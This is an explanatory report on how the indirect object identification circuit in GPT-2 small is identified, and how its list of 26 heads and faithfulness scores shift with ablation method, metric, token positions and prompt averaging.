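# How the list of heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit depends on ablation and metric

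## What is the indirect object task, and how is a head shown to matter?

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of completing a sentence about two people with the name that the sentence has not repeated. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the expected next word is "Mary". The task is a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour through GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019, and listed 26 of its 144 attention heads as the circuit responsible. A head is included in such a list if it passes a test, and there are many possible tests. Later researchers who removed components differently, measured the damage on another scale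 or used an algorithm to search for the circuit obtained other scores and other lists.

### The sentence and its four positions

In the example, "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" the subject. "Mary" is at position IO, the first "John" at S1, the second "John" at S2, and the last word, "to", at END, where the model makes its prediction. A simple rule solves every case: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random choices from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. Every filler is a single token, meaning a word or part of a word that the model reads as one unit. Some prompts mention the subject first and others the indirect object, so the order of the names alone doesn't determine the answer.

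Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored IO above S 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference (a measure of the margin between the two names) of 3.56. The mean probability of the IO name was only 49%. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example from a software library for this kind of research, shows where the remaining probability can go. On a close variant of the example sentence, in which John hands over a bottle of milk, the model assigns 70.07% to "Mary", 4.67% to "the", 4.54% to "John" and 4.11% to "them". Predicting that a name comes next is a separate problem from picking the right name, and some metrics measure only the choice of name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) still uses prompts that follow this pattern and scores them by the same logit difference.

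### The parts of the model

GPT-2 small turns the token at each position into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model's components read from this vector and add their output to it, so at any point it equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. The head's query input at the receiving position and its key inputs at the positions it reads from determine the weights. Its value inputs determine what information it moves. An MLP block works on each position separately. Heads are named by layer and index, both counted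 from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at END into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, each component's input contains the separate outputs of all earlier components, so researchers can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads from it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count 32,491 edges, of which 28,512 join one head to another. Each pair of connected heads has three edges because the earlier head can feed into the later head's query, key or value.

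A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges that supposedly carries out a task. Wang and colleagues' list contains only heads because they left the MLP blocks untouched in the experiments behind it. They also tied each head to a token position, so a head may belong to the circuit at END but not at S2.

### Replacing one head's output

Head 9.6, for example, usually reads from the IO position at END and copies the name there. Ablating the head means replacing its output with a value meant to carry no task information.

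1. Run the model on the example sentence and record the logits of "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it again on the same sentence as far as layer 9, where head 9.6 produces its output.
3. Overwrite that output with the replacement value and leave the other heads in the layer alone.
4. Let all later components compute from the altered stream, and record the logits again.
5. Repeat over many prompts and average the change.

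Activation patching is this same operation where the replacement is an activation saved from a run on a different prompt. The first difference between studies is their choice of replacement. The table lists five options and what each would insert at END in the example, where $A(x)$ is the head's output on prompt $x$.

| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What head 9.6 then contributes |
|---|---|---|
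| Zero | $0$ | Nothing |
| Mean | The average of $A$ over a stated set of prompts | A blend of many names, with no particular one standing out |
| Resample | $A(x')$, where $x'$ is another random IOI prompt | After "After Paul and Anna went to the office, Paul gave a ring to", a push towards "Anna" |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is the same sentence with changed names | Its output on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", where no name occurs twice |
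| Optimal | A constant $a^*$ found by gradient descent | One fixed vector, the same for every prompt, chosen to do the least harm |

Zero ablation is easy to apply, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation, which removes this offset too, gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, which removes what varies across the chosen prompts and keeps what is constant. The choice of prompts therefore matters. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, and the task depends on that repetition, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve information that the ablation should remove. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over ABC prompts, which fill the same templates with three unrelated names. They averaged within each template because the word at a given position may be a verb in one template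 and a noun in another.

Resampling can misalign tokens because prompts differ in length. When the random prompt is longer, Li and Janson use only its opening tokens. "While Paul and Anna were working at the office, Paul gave a ring to" is one token longer than the example, so the activation at the final "to" is replaced with the one from "ring". Counterfactual ablation avoids this because the two sentences match word for word except for the names. However, the replacement still depends on the original sentence, including the store and the drink, so it may preserve some useful information.

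For optimal ablation Li and Janson solve

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(X)\,\|\,M_A(X,a)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the full model's output distribution, $M_A(X,a)$ is the distribution with the head's output set to $a$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between the two. The search starts from the mean and improves on it by gradient descent. Their case for the method is that a badly chosen replacement can mislead later components as well as deprive them of information. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, contains a version of the same recipe, with the ordinary language-modelling loss in place of KL divergence.

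### Two meanings of "resample"

Papers use the names of these methods differently, and "resample ablation" causes the most confusion. Li and Janson use it when the replacement activations come from a random prompt from the task, which has its own repeated name and correct answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use it when they come from an ABC prompt. They pair the normal prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the ABC prompt "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

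*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time and deletes those with little effect. The paper uses the term "interchange interventions". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the replacement activations come from corrupted prompts, which for IOI are sentences with changed names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats "resample ablation" as another synonym for activation patching in general.

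In this report, "resample ablation" means ablation with a random task prompt, as in Li and Janson. "Counterfactual ablation" means ablation with a prompt whose names have been changed, as in Miller and colleagues and in ACDC, regardless of the terms they use. A score labelled "resample" in one study may therefore be comparable to a score labelled "counterfactual" in another.

### Breaking a normal run or repairing a corrupted one

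The experiment so far runs the model on the normal sentence and replaces one head's value with one from elsewhere. It also works in reverse. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) run the model on the normal prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". Finally, they run the corrupted prompt again with one head's saved output from the normal run put back, and check how far the prediction returns to "Mary".

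Corrupting a head in a normal run tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and repairing it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show why the two tests can give different results. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both send it the right signal. Corrupting either A or B in a normal run stops C, so this test finds both. Repairing only A in a corrupted run doesn't restore C, because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two signals, repairing either A or B restores the output, while corrupting just one has no visible effect, so only the repair test finds them.

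Repair also favours late components. The saved output of head 9.6 already includes the normal effects of the heads in layers 0 to 8 that influenced it, so restoring that output may recover the answer even while all those heads are still corrupted.

### One head, or everything outside the circuit

Ablating a single head shows what the model loses when everything else is intact. Testing a proposed circuit requires ablating much more. Wang and colleagues tested the published circuit by ablating the other 118 heads everywhere, and the 26 listed heads at the positions where the circuit does not use them, then measuring how well the remainder performed. The circuit's faithfulness is how close that performance comes to the full model's. Faithfulness is measured for the whole set of heads, so a good score does not establish that each head contributes. Miller and colleagues describe four ways to test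 a set.

| Prompt | Intervention | Result that supports the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ablate the circuit | The model fails |
| Normal | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The model recovers |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | The model still fails |

Restoring only the circuit in a corrupted run is a less strict test than keeping only the circuit in a normal run. Once a head's normal output is restored in a corrupted run, later components outside the circuit can also use it, so the signal can reach the model's output along edges that the circuit does not contain.

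That leakage comes from working with nodes. Replacing a node's output changes what every later component receives, while replacing the value on an edge changes what only one component receives. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, uses the same idea to isolate a head's direct effect. To measure the effect of head 9.6 on the logits, they save all activations on an IOI prompt and on its ABC counterpart. They then rerun the IOI prompt with head 9.6 set to its ABC output and every other head frozen at its original output, while the MLP blocks recompute. Any change in the logits must then come from head 9.6 directly or through MLP blocks, not through another head. To measure the effect on an input to a later head, such as its query, they save the altered input and insert it in another run, where everything after that point recomputes.

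Ordinary ablation cannot always distinguish a head that writes the answer itself from one that only influences another head, but path patching can.

### Measuring the damage

With $\ell_v$ for the logit of token $v$, the logit difference at END is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \ell_{\mathrm{IO}} - \ell_{\mathrm{S}}.$$

The probability of the correct name is

$$P(\mathrm{IO}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\mathrm{IO}}}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}.$$

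The ratio between the probabilities of the two names is therefore $e^{\mathrm{LD}}$. In the TransformerLens example, the logits are 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John", a difference of 2.74, so "Mary" is about 15 times as likely as "John". At the mean difference of 3.56, the ratio is about 35.

KL divergence compares the whole output. If $P$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ the altered model's, then

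$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

These measures can give different results for the same ablation. If an ablation lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount, the logit difference does not change, but the probability of "Mary" falls and the KL divergence rises. An ablation that makes "Mary" more likely is an improvement by probability, and also by logit difference if the logit of "John" rises less, but it is a departure from the original model by KL divergence. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

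Many studies rescale the logit difference. Miller and colleagues report the altered model's value as a percentage of the full model's, so that 100% means a match and a negative figure means that the altered model scores the repeated name higher. For repair experiments Zhang and Nanda use

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

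which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it restores normal performance in full.

All of these quantities are continuous, so a list of heads requires a cut-off. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean effect over all heads. In ACDC, the user sets a threshold in advance, and the algorithm deletes any edge whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than that threshold.

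## Which 26 heads did the 2022 study list, and how did each get in?

Wang and colleagues sort their 26 heads into seven classes and assign each head to one position in the sentence. These 26 head-position pairs make up 1.1% of all such pairs in GPT-2 small. Besides S2 and END, the list uses the position S1+1, the word right after the first mention of the subject ("went" in the example sentence).

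| Heads | Class | Position | Role | Test that admitted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name mover | END | Attend to IO and copy the name to the output | Patching their direct path to the logits lowers the logit difference |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name mover | END | Attend to a name and lower its score | Patching their direct path to the logits raises the logit difference |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition | END | Attend to S2 and turn the name movers away from the subject | Path to the name movers' queries |
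| 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate token | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before | Path to the S-inhibition heads' values |
| 0.10 (fuzzy) | Duplicate token | S2 | As above, with more diffuse attention | Path to the S-inhibition heads' keys |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | S2 | Attend to S1+1 and signal where S1 is | Path to the S-inhibition heads' values |
| 5.8, 5.9 (fuzzy) | Induction | S2 | As above, with weaker or more diffuse attention | Path to the S-inhibition heads' keys |
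| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token | S1+1 | Copy the name at S1 onto the next word | Path to the induction heads' keys |
| 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Backup name mover | END | Take over when the name movers are missing | Direct path to the logits, after removal of the three name movers |

The researchers call three heads "fuzzy" because they attend only weakly to the expected word or also attend to others. The term describes a head's attention pattern, not its importance to the task.

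Wang and colleagues count 26 heads in the paper and name each one in an appendix, but their abstract on the NeurIPS conference site reports 28 heads in seven classes, and the ICLR 2023 listing also gives 28. The 28-head abstract also calls IOI a task "that requires logical reasoning", a phrase missing from the 26-head abstract, so the conference sites probably preserve the abstract of an earlier draft. Neither the paper nor the listings identify the two missing heads, so only the list of 26 can be checked head by head.

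### From the logits back to the first layer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output towards its input, looking at each stage for heads that directly influence the ones they had already found. They used path patching with activations from ABC prompts and averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They then examined what the new heads attend to and named the class accordingly.

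The researchers first patched the direct path from each head's output at END to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally raise it. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these two "negative heads" normally work against the right answer. The researchers speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

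The researchers also checked whether the name movers copy names, because an effect on the logits does not prove that they do. From END, these heads give IO an average of 0.59 of their attention. To test whether they would copy any name they attended to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block, passed it through the matrices that turn what a head attends to into its output, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of cases for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers reversed the sign of the output, the negative heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

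Wang and colleagues next looked for what the name movers depend on. They focused on the name movers' query at END, because the values appeared only to copy words and IO comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. By patching the path into this query, they identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended less to IO and more to S1, which is why the class is called S-inhibition.

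S-inhibition heads attend mostly to S2 and pass on two kinds of information: which name is the subject (the token signal) and where S1 is (the position signal). The researchers separated the two by replacing the four heads' output with output from altered sentences. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact. It fell to 1.77 with the token signal inverted, to −0.99 with the position signal inverted, and to −3.16 with both inverted. In the last case the model preferred the subject almost as strongly as it had preferred the indirect object. A simple sum approximates the results, with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

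$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when a random name replaces the subject's. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

Since S-inhibition heads do not attend to S1, they must get its position from earlier heads. Patching the paths into their values at S2 identified four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 to S1, and the study listed them as duplicate token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the word after S1, as induction heads do. When a word repeats, an induction head attends to the word that followed it earlier and raises that word's score as the next prediction. After "John went to the store, John", it would raise the score of "went". In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output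 to locate S1.

To find "went", an induction head needs information at that position that "John" came just before. Wang and colleagues therefore patched paths into the induction heads' keys at S1+1 and found the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Patching paths into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect.

The three fuzzy heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, were listed separately, for their effect through the keys of the S-inhibition heads. All three raise the logit difference along this path, perhaps by strengthening the position signal. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also have an effect through the keys, but in the opposite direction from their effect through the values. Because a head can raise the logit difference along one path and lower it along another, ablating its whole output measures only the net effect.

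Some evidence for the earlier heads comes from outside the task. The researchers fed the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and measured where each head attended. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest scores for attending to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Head 0.10 did not stand out. In ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

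These results are better evidence for what the heads do than for which heads belong on the list. For all the classes described so far, Wang and colleagues include heads with a "large" or "significant" effect, without giving a numerical cut-off. Each stage also depends on the one before. S-inhibition heads are on the list because they influence 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, so a different choice of name movers would have changed the test for S-inhibition heads, and then the tests for heads earlier in the circuit.

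### The eight backups

Every class has more than one head, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they might have missed others with the same functions. They knocked out all three name movers and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the first path-patching experiment with the name movers knocked out, they found that other heads now performed the same function. They guess that training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, caused the model to develop this ability to compensate.

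The researchers selected the eight heads with the strongest direct effect after the knockout, leaving out those already in another class. All eight exceeded a 2% threshold. The researchers call this selection arbitrary and say the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

The eight backup heads, almost a third of the published circuit, behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to S1, and head 9.7 attends to S2, so these two favour the wrong name. The eight are alike in their effect after the knockout. Testing heads only in the intact model would have given no reason to group them, and might have missed some of them.

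### Three criteria for a whole circuit

After path patching gave them a list of heads, Wang and colleagues tested whether the list was right as a whole. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference over IOI prompts. To compute $F(C)$, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using averages over ABC prompts.

The 2022 study uses a toy case to show why a good score for $F(C)$ is not enough. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, running in parallel, and the model succeeds if either chain works. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ can ablate everything else and still see perfect performance. The circuit is *faithful*, meaning that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small, even though half the mechanism is missing.

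*Completeness* is meant to catch this omission. The researcher removes the same set of nodes $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and compares what is left:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

This incompleteness score should be small for every $K$ inside $C$. In the toy case, let $K$ be all of $C_1$. Removing $K$ leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the model still has $C_2$ and succeeds. The score is therefore large.

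*Minimality* guards against the reverse mistake of listing components that do nothing. Removing a single node from $C_1$ has no visible effect while $C_2$ is working. The criterion therefore allows the researcher to remove other nodes first. For each node $v$ there must be some set $K$, not containing $v$, for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. With $K=C_2$, every node of $C_1$ passes, because its removal now breaks the only remaining chain. The full circuit $C_1\cup C_2$ is therefore minimal even though either chain alone would be faithful.

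### How the 26 heads scored

All three scores depend on which prompts are used to compute the averages. A companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, describes an early version of the work that averaged over IOI prompts instead of ABC prompts. Ablating the seven induction and duplicate token heads then had little effect, because the average still contained the information that some name had been repeated.

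With ABC averages, the published circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, recovering 87% of it. One of the circuit's discoverers later posted a check of its individual connections in the comments on *Some Lessons Learned*, in which the circuit recovered about 50%.

The circuit did less well on completeness. A circuit of 26 heads has far too many subsets to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in different ways. Random subsets gave small incompleteness scores, and so did removing one class of heads at a time. They then used a greedy search, which repeatedly draws ten random heads from the circuit and removes the one that changes the circuit's logit difference most. Some of the resulting sets had incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference. The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.

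A gap of 3.09 is serious because the circuit and the model have lost the same heads, so they differ only in the components outside the circuit, which are active in the model and ablated in the circuit. With those heads removed, components missing from the list make a difference almost as large as the model's normal margin between the names. The sets of removed heads are hard to interpret. One consists of 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which belong to three different classes, and the researchers left the matter for later work.

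For minimality, "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that every head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value. The table gives the full results. Each arrow runs from the circuit's logit difference before the head is removed to its value afterwards.

| Class | Heads removed beforehand | Effect of removing each head |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | None for 9.9, then cumulative | 9.9: 2.62 → 2.26; 10.0: 2.26 → 1.91; 9.6: 1.91 → 2.11 |
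| Negative name mover | The other negative head | 10.7: 3.13 → 4.07; 11.10: 3.27 → 4.07 |
| S-inhibition | The other three | 8.10: 1.01 → 0.24; 7.9: 0.92 → 0.24; 8.6: 0.86 → 0.24; 7.3: 0.43 → 0.24 |
| Duplicate token | The other two | 0.1: 1.90 → 0.60; 0.10: 1.66 → 0.60; 3.0: 1.05 → 0.60 |
| Induction | The other three | 5.5: 2.12 → 0.97; 6.9: 1.46 → 0.97 |
| Induction (fuzzy) | Both negative heads | 5.9: 4.07 → 3.33; 5.8: 4.07 → 3.83 |
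| Previous token | The other one | 4.11: 2.28 → 1.31; 2.2: 1.75 → 1.31 |
| Backup name mover | The name movers, then cumulative | 10.10: 2.11 → 1.88; 10.6: 1.88 → 1.65; 10.2: 1.65 → 1.49; 10.1: 1.49 → 1.37; 11.2: 1.37 → 0.95; 9.7: 0.95 → 0.81 |
| Backup name mover | All name movers and negative heads | 9.0: 0.45 → 0.41; 11.9: 0.45 → 0.41 |

Heads 9.0 and 11.9 pass by the narrowest margin, with a change of 0.04, just over 1% of 3.56. The fuzzy duplicate token head, 0.10, has a change of 1.06, more than twice that of head 3.0, whose attention is much cleaner. Removing head 9.6, one of the three original name movers, after the other two raises the logit difference by 0.20. It still passes because minimality uses the absolute size of the change, so a head can qualify whether removing it raises or lowers the logit difference.

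These numbers can't be used to rank all 26 heads, because the set removed beforehand varies from row to row. The researchers also chose those sets to bring out an effect. Removing the rest of the class was enough for most heads, but some needed a more careful choice, such as removing the negative heads before testing 5.8 and 5.9. The 1% minimum therefore shows only that each head matters under some condition, which is all the definition requires.

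The starting value of 2.62 should be the score of the whole circuit, because nothing has been removed before head 9.9, but the reported faithfulness implies a score of 3.10. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Half the heads, and a closer match

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a "naive circuit" with 13 heads, half the published list: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. It has no backup or negative name movers.

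The naive circuit, which has 13 heads, comes within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. That is closer than the published 26-head circuit, which misses by 0.46, though the researchers call the two comparable. Someone selecting a circuit by faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen the naive one. The published circuit may do worse partly because it includes two negative heads, which lower the logit difference. Removing both raises its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's.

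The argument for including the other 13 heads is that they make the circuit more complete. When the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads from the naive circuit, it did much worse than the full model with the same heads removed, so it was clearly missing something. The published circuit passed those tests and captures more of the model's redundancy. But under the greedy search, the harshest test available in 2022, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

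### What the tests left intact

Wang and colleagues did not ablate any MLP blocks in their tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, so the 87% is the performance of the 26 heads together with all 12 MLP blocks intact.

A separate exploratory experiment shows that this help is substantial. Knocking out the first MLP block alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model gave the repeated name the higher logit. Knocking out any other single block had little effect, but knocking out all the blocks after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later blocks show the same redundancy that led the researchers to test heads in groups.

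The list also describes an average over 15 templates. *Some Lessons Learned* says that the circuits for different templates probably differ in ways the researchers do not understand. They could not explain why the logit difference varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about 40%. They suspect that they found the circuit most active across the whole set of prompts.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that finds the answer by detecting repetition should struggle if both names are repeated. To test this, they inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the second mention of the subject. On these prompts the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the subject above the indirect object 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra sentence about the subject did not have this effect, so added length was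 not the cause. The result supports the role given to the duplicate token and induction heads. But on these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of the indirect object. The tests behind the list could not have covered this behavior, because neither the IOI nor the ABC prompts mention the indirect object a second time.

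## How does the published circuit score under other tests?

Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% for the published circuit by mean-ablating the heads outside it. Miller and colleagues varied the test on the same circuit, and some versions gave scores well above 100%.

### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues describe any ablation test of a circuit by six choices. The table compares the 2022 test with the one used in ACDC, the automated search by Conmy and colleagues.

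| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
| Value | Zero, random noise, a mean, or an activation from another prompt | Mean over ABC prompts | Activation from a corrupted prompt |
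| Token positions | All, or only those that the circuit specifies | Specified | All |
| Direction | Damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one | Damage | Damage |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

The two tests use the same task and model but otherwise share only the direction of ablation and the set of components ablated. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, covering several models and tasks, and found no two that made all six choices the same way.

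### Cutting connections instead of heads

The published circuit lists heads and also specifies which heads feed which others, and at which token positions. A test that ablates nodes doesn't check most of these connections. For example, while all 26 heads are intact, a previous token head can send its output straight to a name mover, although the published circuit has no such connection.

Miller and colleagues therefore ablated every edge outside the diagram. The score was substantially higher than in the node test, even though this removes more of the model. When the test also took token positions into account, the median was well over 100%, and in a forum post about the work the researchers put the average close to 150%.

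A score of 150% is worse than one of 87%, because the circuit is meant to match the full model, which corresponds to a score of 100%. The full model's mean logit difference is 3.56, so a score of 150% would mean a logit difference of 5.34. At those values, the full model would give "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", and the isolated circuit would give it about 200 times. The circuit would miss the model's logit difference by 1.78, compared with 0.46 in the original test. Cutting the unlisted connections raised the score, so their net effect in the node test must have been to lower the logit difference. An accurate account of the model would have to include whatever causes this effect.

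Miller and colleagues consider the result of the edge test at specified positions the most worrying because this test best represents the 2022 hypothesis. The other versions leave part of the diagram untested. However, the edge test is stronger evidence against the diagram's connections than against its list of heads, because the same 26 heads came much closer to the full model when all connections between them were kept.

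### Other values, positions and prompts

Miller and colleagues also tried counterfactual ablation, which uses activations from individual ABC prompts instead of the mean. This gave systematically lower scores. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated nodes (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated edges.

Token positions mattered too. Ablating at every position, instead of following the positions in the circuit's specification, consistently lowered the scores.

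The circuit's score also depends on the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues used about seven ABC prompts per template. Miller and colleagues varied this number and found that the score rose steadily as the number increased. In their forum post, they report that averaging only about four prompts reproduces the 87%. They suggest that a mean over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers, while a mean over many prompts only removes information. They also noticed that a public implementation of the IOI experiments divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates, and they suspect that the original code did the same by accident. If so, the 87% partly reflects a noisy estimate of the mean.

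The order of the names changes the circuit's score even when the ablation stays the same. Researchers call the two orders ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object and the last letter is the answer. The usual example about Mary and John is an ABBA prompt, and becomes BABA if it begins "When John and Mary". Miller and colleagues scored the two orders separately and found that the circuit scored systematically higher on BABA prompts.

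The same asymmetry appears in newer circuits for this task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for four GPT-2 circuits, each found by an automated method on a different set of prompts. All four scored higher on BABA than on ABBA. Even the circuit found on ABBA prompts scored 0.20 on BABA and −0.12 on ABBA. So the asymmetry is not specific to the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues chose, and it may come from the model or from how these tests treat the two orders.

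### Averages and individual prompts

A percentage for a whole set of prompts also requires a decision about when to average. Writing $\mathrm{LD}_C$ for the logit difference with only the circuit intact and $\mathrm{LD}_M$ for the full model's, the two options are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{LD}_C]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{LD}_M]} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{LD}_C}{\mathrm{LD}_M}\right].$$

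The left formula averages over the prompts and then takes the percentage, while the right formula takes a percentage for each prompt and then averages. Two made-up prompts show how much the results can differ.

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average first, then take the percentage | 2.25 | 2.25 | 100% |
| Take percentages first, then average | | | 187.5% |

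The circuit gets a perfect score under the first method, although it matches the model on neither prompt, because its shortfall of 1 on prompt 1 cancels its excess of 1 on prompt 2. Under the second method it scores far too high, mostly because prompt 2 has a small denominator.

The 2022 study averaged across prompts before calculating a percentage. Miller and colleagues found that calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. A peer reviewer of the 2022 study had raised this point, and its researchers replied that the two calculations agree because averaging is linear. However, the results can differ because the percentage calculation divides by a quantity that varies from prompt to prompt.

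Neither number describes a typical prompt, because the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Outliers like these can come from dividing by a small number. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000%. But scores varied widely even without the outliers, and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points.

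Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low variance as well as a good average, since researchers may otherwise have selected it partly because its errors cancel. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a forum post about a different kind of circuit, says that someone who zero- or mean-ablates many nodes in a large graph can get the right answer from very few remaining nodes by choosing a set of important nodes whose effects cancel. Wang and colleagues did not select their heads by optimising the final score, so the warning applies more to automated searches, but their score would not reveal such cancellation either.

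uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. They used edge-level counterfactual ablation and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit. They sampled 1,000 normal and 1,000 corrupted prompts and combined each of the former with each of the latter, for a million pairs. The two prompts in a pair could differ in the place and the object as well as the names. This is harsher than the usual pairing, but they consider it fair because the 2022 account of the mechanism does not involve the place or the object.

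The mean divergence was 5.15, with a standard deviation of 1.70 and a range from 0.03 to 14.64. A published circuit for another GPT-2 task, completing a range of years with a later year, had a lower mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. The worst IOI case was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top prediction was "Tiffany", while the circuit's top two were "them" and "the".

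In eight of the ten worst cases the circuit's top prediction was "them", an error that the logit difference can't measure. In the other two it was the correct name, which is hard to reconcile with the reported divergences of more than 13. The divergence should be small when the circuit's top prediction is the word that the model strongly favours. The reported divergences are therefore less reliable than the examples of wrong predictions.

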